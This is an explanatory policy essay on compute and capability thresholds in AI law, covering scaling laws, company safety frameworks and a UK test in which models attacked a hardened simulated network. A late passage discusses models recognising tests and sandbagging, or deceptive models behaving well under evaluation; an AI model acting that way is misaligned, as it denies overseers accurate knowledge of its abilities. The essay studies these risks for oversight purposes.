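Compute is linked to capability through loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the whole text. A model that always gave the right token a 25% chance would have a loss of 1.39. At 50% the loss would be 0.69, and at 100% it would be zero.

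Scaling laws are formulas for how loss falls as models and datasets grow. Kaplan and colleagues published influential ones in 2020. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) builds on a later form:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model was, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate the constants E, A, B, α and β by training many models of different sizes. In 2022, DeepMind estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 for its Chinchilla models.

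With those constants, a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens should have a loss of about 1.86. If the developer then uses ten times as much compute, making both the model and the dataset about 3.2 times larger, the predicted loss falls by 0.05, to 1.81. Another tenfold increase lowers it by only 0.035. The gains shrink predictably, so a developer can forecast the loss of a huge run from a series of small ones.

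The formula cannot predict which abilities appear at which loss. Heim and Koessler point out that larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and that an ability can seem to jump while the loss falls smoothly. Estimates of the average relationship between compute and ability are rough. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a forum post, estimates that the length of the tasks models can complete grows fivefold for every tenfold increase in training compute. That figure drops to about 3.2 when the estimate uses only GPT models, of which there were four.

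Inferring danger from capability adds more uncertainty, because the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler explain that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. These errors compound. If each correlation were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

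### What else a law could measure

Parameter count is even easier to measure than training compute, but it doesn't reflect how long the developer trained the model or how many parameters are active at once. Trinity Large and the largest Llama 3 model both have about 400 billion parameters, yet the Llama model took nearly 30 times as much compute to train.

Benchmark scores, like other capability tests, need a trained model, and benchmarks go out of date as models master them.

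Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks it creates. A user threshold suits social networks because their harm depends on their reach. But an AI model can be dangerous with only a handful of users, or with none outside the company that built it, and the developer learns how many people use it only after release. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published a month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, makes the same point about timing and adds that compute tracks a model's performance better than user numbers or spending do.

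Effective compute would be a better measure in principle. It adjusts the raw number of operations for algorithmic efficiency, so a training run whose methods are twice as efficient counts double. But regulators would need to know how efficient each developer's methods are, and those methods are among the developer's most valuable secrets.

A law could also regulate companies instead of models, for example by covering any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research. This approach has become more attractive as development has spread beyond one big training run. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took under a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, which suggests that counting compute model by model leaves out much of the compute used in development. A company-wide rule would cover experiments, unreleased models and the security of the whole laboratory,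 and nobody would have to decide when a heavily updated model becomes a new one.

A company-wide spending rule does not identify which models to test. A large technology company may have hundreds, most of them harmless, while a small company with one dangerous model falls below the spending threshold. Companies could also stay under the threshold by dividing the work among affiliates, unless the law adds their spending together. Spending is a sensible trigger for security rules and published safety frameworks, which concern the whole organisation, but compute is better for choosing which models need testing. The FRONTIER Act in Congress uses both.

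### A first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter, not as a measure of risk. They compare it to the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, in which a contaminant above a certain concentration leads to a more thorough study but does not by itself show that the site is causing harm.

They also propose that a crude measure should trigger light duties that a developer can later drop, while more burdensome or permanent duties should depend on a more precise measure. If lawmakers attach strict duties to a compute threshold, they should set it higher so that it catches fewer models by mistake.

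Transformer argues that the alternative to a filter, running dangerous-capability tests on every new model, would ruin many start-ups and waste thousands of evaluations on models that obviously cannot cause the harm in question. It proposes putting the threshold just above the models that testers already understand. If the next generation also proves harmless, the regulator raises the threshold and repeats the process.

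Missing a dangerous model is a much worse error for a compute threshold than catching a harmless one, whose developer only has to do some paperwork and pay for some tests. The most important objections are therefore those that explain how a dangerous model could fall below the threshold.

### Better methods need less compute

Algorithms become more efficient every year, so reaching a given capability takes less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a tenfold reduction takes ln 10 / ln r years, or about 2.1 years at a commonly used estimate of r = 3. After that time, a model that had needed 10^26 FLOP, enough to fall under California's law, would need only 10^25, and its developer would have no duties under that law as a frontier developer.

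A more recent measurement suggests a slower rate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of published model recipes and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were mostly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given score would fall from 10^26 to 10^25 operations in about 3.6 years.

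That figure comes from very small models, the largest trained with 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones, which would make the true rate lower for large models. Other effects would make it higher. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little in small runs but much more in large ones, so an experiment at 10^19 FLOP would miss part of their benefit. The experiment also used public recipes, and the leading companies probably have better ones. A rate between two- and threefold a year for pre-training seems a reasonable working assumption, but nobody has measured it at the scale where the laws apply.

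Scale-dependent gains give defenders of thresholds a partial answer. If a new method works best in enormous runs, small developers cannot use it to close the whole gap. The leading companies also benefit from every improvement in methods, which lets a 10^26 FLOP run produce a stronger model than before. The most dangerous abilities should therefore still appear first in the biggest runs. A threshold can catch those abilities when they first appear, even if it misses the models that reproduce them with less compute a few years later.

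Whether missing the copies matters depends on what society does in the meantime. Heim and Koessler treat the efficiency rate as an upper limit on how fast a threshold may have to fall. If software companies use a powerful model to find and fix security holes, a copy made three years later may pose little threat, and the threshold can stay where it is or even rise. I expect this kind of preparation to be least reliable for biology, because building a vaccine stockpile takes far longer than patching software.

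### Small models can be dangerous too

Some models pose a specific danger without being generally capable. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that specialised biological tools, such as models that predict protein structure, take about a hundredth as much compute to train as general-purpose models. They doubt that a lower threshold for biology would solve this problem. Researchers have not established scaling laws for these tools, whose abilities depend heavily on data quality, and a threshold low enough to catch them would cover a great many laboratories.

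Distillation is harder to dismiss, because the student model can inherit general abilities from a much larger teacher. Suppose a developer trains a student with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens written by the largest Llama 3 model. Training the student takes about 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, and generating the text takes another 8.1 × 10^23. The EU's guidelines would count the compute used to generate the text if the data stay private, but the total would still be less than a tenth of the EU threshold. With its parameters compressed to four bits each, the student would fit in about 4 gigabytes of memory and run on an ordinary laptop, where no cloud provider could monitor it.

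Developers have other ways to build on compute that someone else has already used. Ansari cites a list by Pistillo and Villalobos that includes fine-tuning an existing model, reusing parts of one, and expanding a small trained model into a larger one. A rule that counted only the new developer's own operations would miss most of the computation behind the new model.

In these cases, however, a bigger model usually came first. If the law required the developer of that model, the teacher, to test it, regulators would probably learn of a dangerous ability before anyone distilled the model. They could then require the developer to watch for customers who collect outputs in bulk, or to withhold the parameters. These measures no longer help once the teacher's parameters are public, and testing teachers does not address biological tools that were trained without one. Those tools need their own rules,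 as do the DNA suppliers and laboratories that someone would need to turn a design into a pathogen.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training compute. They knew that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. But they did not expect it to let a model skip several generations, and this part of their argument has held up less well than the rest.

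*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pre-training losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. On a capability index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. If Lorica's scores use the same scale, o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o equals more than three and a half years of progress at the slower rate.

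A 10^26 FLOP threshold could easily have missed that jump. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) lists GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. o3 would have crossed the threshold only if OpenAI had used another 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP on post-training, more than one and a half times the original amount. DeepSeek-R1 is an even clearer case. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding when DeepSeek released it in January 2025. Its base model had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the reinforcement learning would not have brought the total anywhere near 10^25.

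Lawmakers can count the compute used for reinforcement learning toward a threshold, and both California and the EU now do. But an operation used for reinforcement learning may add much more or much less capability than one used for pre-training, so two models with the same total compute can have very different capabilities. Heim and Koessler also warned that developers would have to recalculate the total for every new version. That is inconvenient, but someone should re-examine a model that gets most of its improvement after pre-training.

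Inference compute is a bigger gap. Ansari finds that the EU's threshold, Biden's executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice all ignore it. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given many attempts at each problem might match one trained with 10^26. Ansari cites no measurement for those numbers, but the general effect is real. Epoch AI notes that longer reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and greater use of inference compute all arrived within the same few months, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to faster progress. One of its four measures, a coding test that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The gains may therefore depend partly on letting models use tools or make more attempts.

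Transformer suggests adding reinforcement learning or inference compute to the threshold. Adding inference compute would work badly. A popular chatbot that helps with homework could exceed any reasonable threshold within weeks, while a user could have a 70-billion-parameter model make a thousand attempts at one problem, each 10,000 tokens long, for about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. That is less than a four-millionth of the compute used to train the model, so it would barely change the total. It makes more sense to let testers use a lot of inference compute, so that they see what a determined user could get the model to do.

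Sara Hooker made some of these criticisms in 2024, when she led the AI company Cohere's research lab. As Ansari summarises her paper, she argued that the relationship between compute and risk was unstable and that thresholds ignored what happens after training. Heim and Koessler replied that she had misdescribed the laws, which already used compute to trigger further checks. Her conclusion that thresholds were shortsighted deserves some caution, because Cohere sold language models and had a commercial interest in where governments set them. But she was right about inference, and she made the point before the first reasoning models came out.

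### A fixed number catches more models every year

While some dangerous models slip under a fixed threshold, more and more ordinary ones rise above it. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. They then forecast the numbers through 2028 in four steps:

- They projected the world's total AI compute, with a median growth rate of about 4.1-fold a year. This combines a detailed forecast of 3.4-fold with a historical rate of 6.3-fold, and gives the forecast three times the weight.
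- They assumed that 40% of the compute would go to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that.
- They assumed that the largest run each year would use between 5% and 50% of this training compute.
- They divided the rest among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for instance, models within a factor of ten of the largest took 90% of the total.

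They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The table gives the median and, in brackets, the range that contained 90% of the results.

| Year | Released by year's end, above 10^25 FLOP | Released by year's end, above 10^26 FLOP | Released that year, within tenfold of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
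| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning checked their method by applying it to 2020–2023, and the true numbers all fell within the predicted ranges. But those years were part of the data they had used to build the model, so this is weaker evidence than a test on new data would be. Their dataset also leaves out obscure models, which would make the forecasts too low. However, their assumption that 40% of compute goes to training released models looks high compared with Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI, and a lower share would mean fewer models above each threshold. The forecasts also include models that no company offers in Europe or the United States. I trust the direction of the forecasts much more than the specific numbers.

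A regulator needs more staff to review 165 models than to review 30. But many of the 165 will come from the same companies, which can reuse their safety frameworks and much of their testing, and some will be out of use by 2028. The burden on small developers also depends on which duties apply to them. Under the American state laws, a company with less than $500 million in revenue is exempt from the heavier duties, however many models it trains.

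Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the largest run. For example, a regulator could identify the largest existing model every three months and cover any new model trained with at least a tenth of its compute. If the record rose from 5 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. This would keep the number of newly covered models roughly constant, as the last column of the table shows.

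A relative threshold works well for watching the frontier, but it works badly if the danger lies in a particular ability. A model that can help someone build a weapon does not become safer when a competitor trains one ten times larger, yet the rules would no longer cover new models of its size. One company could exempt all its rivals from regulation with a single enormous training run. Because laboratories keep some of their largest models private, developers might not know where the threshold was until the regulator announced it.

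### What OpenAI's loss figures add

In November 2026, OpenAI published unusually direct evidence of how its models have improved. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that companies use pre-training loss, also called log-perplexity, as a common measure of progress. He released the figures for 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code.

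METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the trend in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The probability that a typical model gave to the correct next token grew by about 2% a year at the earlier rate and about 17% a year at the later one.

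Scaling laws suggest a slowdown, because each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before. To speed up this much, OpenAI must have increased its compute very sharply, improved its methods, or both. The published chart doesn't show which, because it plots loss against dates. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training FLOP instead. Regulators need that chart because a compute threshold would easily catch the new models if they took vastly more compute, but would now admit much stronger models than it did a year ago if they took about the same amount.

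Plausibly, both happened together. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI struggled to scale up pre-training for about two years, then solved the problem in early 2026 and could apply two years of delayed research and a large stock of unused computing power almost at once. If so, the acceleration was a one-time catch-up. Efficiency gains can then arrive in bursts, and a regulator relying on an average yearly rate could find its threshold badly out of date within months.

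The measurements are somewhat uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. The code sample is also small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

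Even if the loss figures are right, they have been a poor guide to what OpenAI's models can do. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pre-training losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from post-training and reasoning. In 2026, by contrast, loss broke sharply from its earlier trend while two broad capability indices did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a model that predicts text better may not yet gain as much from thinking for longer.

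Training compute still separates frontier models from the thousands of small models that pose no comparable danger, because the two groups differ in compute by several powers of ten. It no longer ranks models by danger when their compute is within a factor of ten or so. Most of the legal disputes are about differences that small, including the choice between thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

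Loss would not be a simple replacement for compute. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training but does not depend on reinforcement learning. Companies also cannot compare their losses directly. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models each give a word a 25% chance. If one treats the word as a single token, its loss is 1.39. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a 50% chance, its loss per token is 0.69, although it predicted the word no better. Measuring loss per character would fix that problem, but the companies would still have to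 agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

### Keeping a threshold useful

A threshold has to count the compute that makes models capable today, including reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and has to be checked again when a developer substantially updates a model. It also needs a way to cover models below it. The European Commission has the power to designate a model, and some versions of SB 1047 had a clause that covered models with similar capabilities. Transformer admits that such a clause is "a bit of a fudge", but without one, a threshold of 10^25 or more would not have covered DeepSeek-R1.

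Officials also have to keep updating the threshold. Heim and Koessler wanted them to consider an update at least every couple of months. The July version of the FRONTIER Act uses a two-year cycle, during which the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 3.5 at Patel and Han's rate and by a factor of nine at the threefold rate. Officials should also update the threshold for the right reasons. The EU's law tells the Commission to consider better hardware as well as better algorithms, but cheaper chips only let more people afford a 10^25 FLOP model and do not make it any more capable.

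Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to find new dangers at the frontier should rise as the largest training runs grow. One meant to keep a known dangerous ability from spreading widely should fall as training becomes more efficient, even though it will then cover more developers, including smaller ones. Because a single threshold can't do both, a law could use a high one for early notification and testing, and add a lower one for a particular danger once tests have found it.

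As the link between compute and capability weakens, laws should impose lighter requirements based on compute alone. Requiring notification and testing remains reasonable, since a developer that can afford a 10^26 FLOP training run can afford to test the model. Blocking a release because of a FLOP count is much harder to justify, unless regulators believe no test could show the model to be safe.

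## How is a capability threshold set and tested?

To set a capability threshold, the writer names a harm, describes how a person or an AI system could cause it, and identifies a measurable ability that would enable it. The writer then specifies how to test for that ability and what safeguards a model must have if it has the ability.

### From a harm to a safeguard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, follows these steps for new chemical and biological weapons. The harm is an attack with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. To carry it out, a team would have to design an agent, check that it works, prepare it for use and spread it. The policy's scenario involves a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The obstacle for such a team is scarce expertise, because it would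 need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model therefore crosses the threshold if it could replace that specialist.

The comparison needs a fixed baseline, and Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If a developer instead compared each new model with the previous one, small increases in risk could add up without any model crossing the threshold. For example, if the threshold were a rise of five percentage points in a team's chance of success, five successive models could each add two points, for a total of ten, without crossing it.

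Nobody can directly test whether a model helps people make a weapon, since that would mean making one. Testers instead use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory procedure, experts' ratings of a model's plans, or trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't. A high score on one substitute can mislead, because it may cover only some of the stages involved. If a team using the model had a 90% chance of completing each of three stages but a 10% chance at the fourth, it would complete all four only about 7% of the time. The most important stage to test is therefore the one where people most often fail.

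Anthropic no longer specifies the tests far in advance, saying that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about them. It instead asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. This lets testers adapt as models change, but makes it harder for an outsider to show that a company has broken its own rule. Anthropic acknowledges that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

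The last step is to choose the safeguards. For new weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as those it already uses against known ones: classifiers that screen requests and answers, special access for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security for the model's parameters. For the industry as a whole, it recommends stronger safeguards, so that even a well-resourced group would be unlikely to get past them or steal the model. Meeting that standard would probably require security that can stop most operations by leading state-backed hackers.

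### Why companies seldom use risk thresholds

A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be, with severity measured in deaths or economic damage, for instance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI companies, gives the example of aviation, where regulators limit the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. Regulators can set this limit because they have accident data and understand how aircraft fail. AI companies lack both the data and the understanding for the harms that concern them most.

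Suppose a regulator would tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model causes a mass-casualty attack. It might estimate that 50 people a year will try to use the model for such an attack, that 1 in 100 of them will get past the safeguards, and that 1 in 1,000 of those will succeed because of the model's help. The risk is then about 1 in 2,000 per year, which is too high. If only five people try, it is about 1 in 20,000, and the model passes. No one can estimate the number of attackers to within a factor of ten, so whether the model passes depends largely on a guess.

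A capability threshold avoids that guess because it depends only on how much the model could help someone do harm. This makes it easier to apply, but it leaves out how many people want to do harm, how well the safeguards work and how prepared society is. The Frontier Model Forum considers it an effective compromise between compute thresholds and risk thresholds, and says capability thresholds had become the most common kind in company frameworks by early 2025.

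Meta instead based its thresholds that year on outcomes. It lists intolerable outcomes and the scenarios that could lead to them, then tests whether a model could *uniquely* enable a scenario. The scenarios should stay relevant as models change, but the uniqueness test has a weakness. If two companies' models offer the same dangerous help, neither is unique, and both might pass.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise

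OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks model capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and defines two levels for each, High and Critical. According to OpenAI, a model at the High level could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could introduce unprecedented ones.

In biology, this division closely matches Anthropic's. Anthropic's lower threshold covers models that significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make known types of weapon, and its upper threshold covers help with new ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the biology level covers a model that helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Because this definition refers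 to expected harm, it is partly a risk threshold. DeepMind also uses early-warning tests, which are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches the level.

All three companies decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. Since its first framework in 2023, OpenAI has had staff report their findings to an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. At DeepMind, a corporate governance body judges whether the case for release is adequate. Anthropic, however, promises that at least one disinterested outside expert will review its published risk reports once its models can largely automate AI research.

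OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened their promises, in each case with competitors in mind. OpenAI had said it would release nothing above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 the company said it would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI also moved persuasion, such as political influence campaigns, out of its framework.

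Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026. It had presented its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic commits to the industry-wide measures only if it is confident that other developers are following them too. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

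That argument depends on how much one company's restraint influences the others. If rivals ignore it, stopping alone achieves little, but if every company waits for the others, none will stop. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, accepts that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment Anthropic would not keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic concludes that outside bodies should ultimately judge every frontier developer's safety case, which would remove the need for one company to move first.

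The companies have meanwhile become stricter with their existing models. When OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its unreleased Astra model, it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training. OpenAI describes a further check on the model's alignment that can block even internal use. Anthropic went further in one respect on 30 November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

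### A test of OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out novel attacks from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High.

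In November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute came closest to testing the second of these abilities. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a cyber range, or simulated network, called Zero Energy. The designers of the institute's earlier ranges had planted a weak route for models to find, but Zero Energy had none, so a model had to discover its own way in.

The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest account of its design. The institute built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the architecture. The range has separate groups of Windows accounts and computers for the company's corporate, management and research parts. Its defences include single sign-on, a dedicated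 computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors individual machines for attacks.

Each model started on a computer with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no network login details. Its goal was to gain control of the Windows systems in the research section by recovering the main administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. It received no help beyond this objective and had no internet access. The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra without OpenAI's cyber safeguards from 10 to 13 November, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

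| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes out of twelve are hard to attribute to luck, since a model with a 75% success rate would achieve that only about 3% of the time.

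How the models attacked matters as much as their score, because OpenAI's definition requires a *novel* attack. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The AI Security Institute had not seen this in its ranges before. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range in April, but that range was a small, weakly defended network with a planted route, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

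The "start to finish" part of the definition has weaker support. A mistake in the router's setup let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the computers on its outer edge. The institute says this amounted to assuming an attacker already had a foothold, and it plans to test attacks that start with and without one separately.

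The "hardened" systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and the institute had turned off one set of Windows protections because it did not work well inside the simulation. No security team watched for intruders or responded to them, so the test did not measure whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access. The network was small and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in.

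The institute says that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating, and this seems right despite the router mistake. The models had no login details, faced real defences and had to invent much of the attack. The framework has two criteria for Critical and requires a model to meet only one. The results do not address the other, which would require tests on many kinds of real critical system.

OpenAI's system card of 17 November rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), but OpenAI still released the model, with tighter safeguards. Approved security users can get a version that refuses fewer requests, with monitoring still in place. After a model crosses the threshold, public safety depends mostly on how well such measures work.

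OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 would get at least one answer 83% of the time. Monitoring should stop many such people before their twentieth attempt, and one answer is far from a completed attack. To judge the risk, a regulator would need to know not only the refusal rate but also how quickly OpenAI detects repeated attempts and what it does about them.

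### What the tests can miss

Thieves can steal a model's parameters, and the developer's staff may already be using the model, before a conclusive test is possible. Testing during training reduces this problem but does not remove it. In August, OpenAI could not yet say whether Astra was Critical, but it acted on preliminary results, more than three months before the institute published its findings. Because conclusive tests come late, it is sensible to take precautions when a developer cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold, although this will sometimes delay a harmless model.

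Forecasting could give more warning, but recent forecasts have underestimated progress. In November 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models substantially exceeded both trends. The institute also spent five months designing, building and securing a test called Zero Energy, which it expected to last, but models solved it the first time anyone used it.

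Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has a similar timing problem. The company considers it crossed if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. If more compute and better methods would normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, a doubled pace would produce two years' gains in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Waiting to measure such a year would mean acting far too late, so the threshold also covers a doubling that Anthropic expects.

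Tests can also underestimate a model. A failure is weaker evidence than a success, because the testers may have given the model too little time, poor tools or too few attempts. A model that can complete an attack one time in 20 would fail all of 12 test runs 54% of the time, yet an attacker who made 100 attempts at $168 each would spend $16,800 and almost certainly succeed at least once. The institute says that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

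Different testers can reach different conclusions about the same model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, reported that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. On the UK institute's range, every completed run succeeded. The results don't directly contradict each other, because the targets differed and the router mistake helped the models in the UK test. But a regulator with only Irregular's report would have had good reason to rate the model below Critical.

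Irregular's simpler tests had also become too easy to separate the models. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%, though the two performed completely differently on Zero Energy. Testers can respond with harder tasks, larger budgets and repeated attempts, and the institute describes its own result as "a floor, not a ceiling". This approach works only as long as someone can build harder tests quickly enough.

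More troublingly, a model might behave differently when it detects a test. It might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or act more cautiously than it would in real use. OpenAI's framework lists sandbagging as an area for further research, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Developers can look for warning signs in a model's written reasoning, make tests resemble ordinary work, or train the model on the task to bring out what it can do, but none of these methods guarantees an accurate result.

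How much this matters depends on the test. A model that breaks into Zero Energy has shown that it can, whatever it detected about the setting. Low scores are less trustworthy. Tests of whether a model would deceive or sabotage its users are also less trustworthy, because a deceptive model would behave well in them too. A safety case that rests on what a model cannot or would not do therefore needs much stronger evidence than a finding that the model is dangerous.

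Developers run many of the tests themselves, and they have a financial interest in the outcome. GovAI says that Anthropic's new risk reports make the company more transparent but still rely largely on self-reporting. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the 2025 framework for setting no clear level of assurance and giving little detail about the tests. It also notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. Mowshowitz, writing as TheZvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI tracks only risks that fit a specific, measurable threat, so the framework can miss a danger that nobody has defined in advance.

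Outside testing is the obvious remedy, and the British case shows that it can work, but the institute needed OpenAI's cooperation to get an unreleased model without its safeguards. Company staff also know the model better than outside testers do and can test it much earlier. It is probably best for developers to test throughout training and for outsiders to repeat the most important tests, with a legal right to the access they need.

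### Using compute and capability together

A two-stage law would use compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler proposed, and then decide what happens to each model based on its test results. Amodei described a version that Anthropic was proposing to legislators in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He had supported transparency laws while the risks were still unclear, but he argued that Mythos Preview's cyber abilities had made binding rules necessary.

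Under the proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of human control over AI systems
- automated research that could speed up the other three

The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the assessment indicated an unacceptable risk, the government could block or deter the model's deployment. Developers would also have to protect their models' parameters, look for weaknesses in their own security, and promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

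Amodei wants to limit the blocking power to these four risks and to include protections against political favouritism. Without such limits, officials could use safety as a pretext for punishing a company they disliked. Some observers suspected this of the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic that same month. If the test result were published, the company could challenge it in court.

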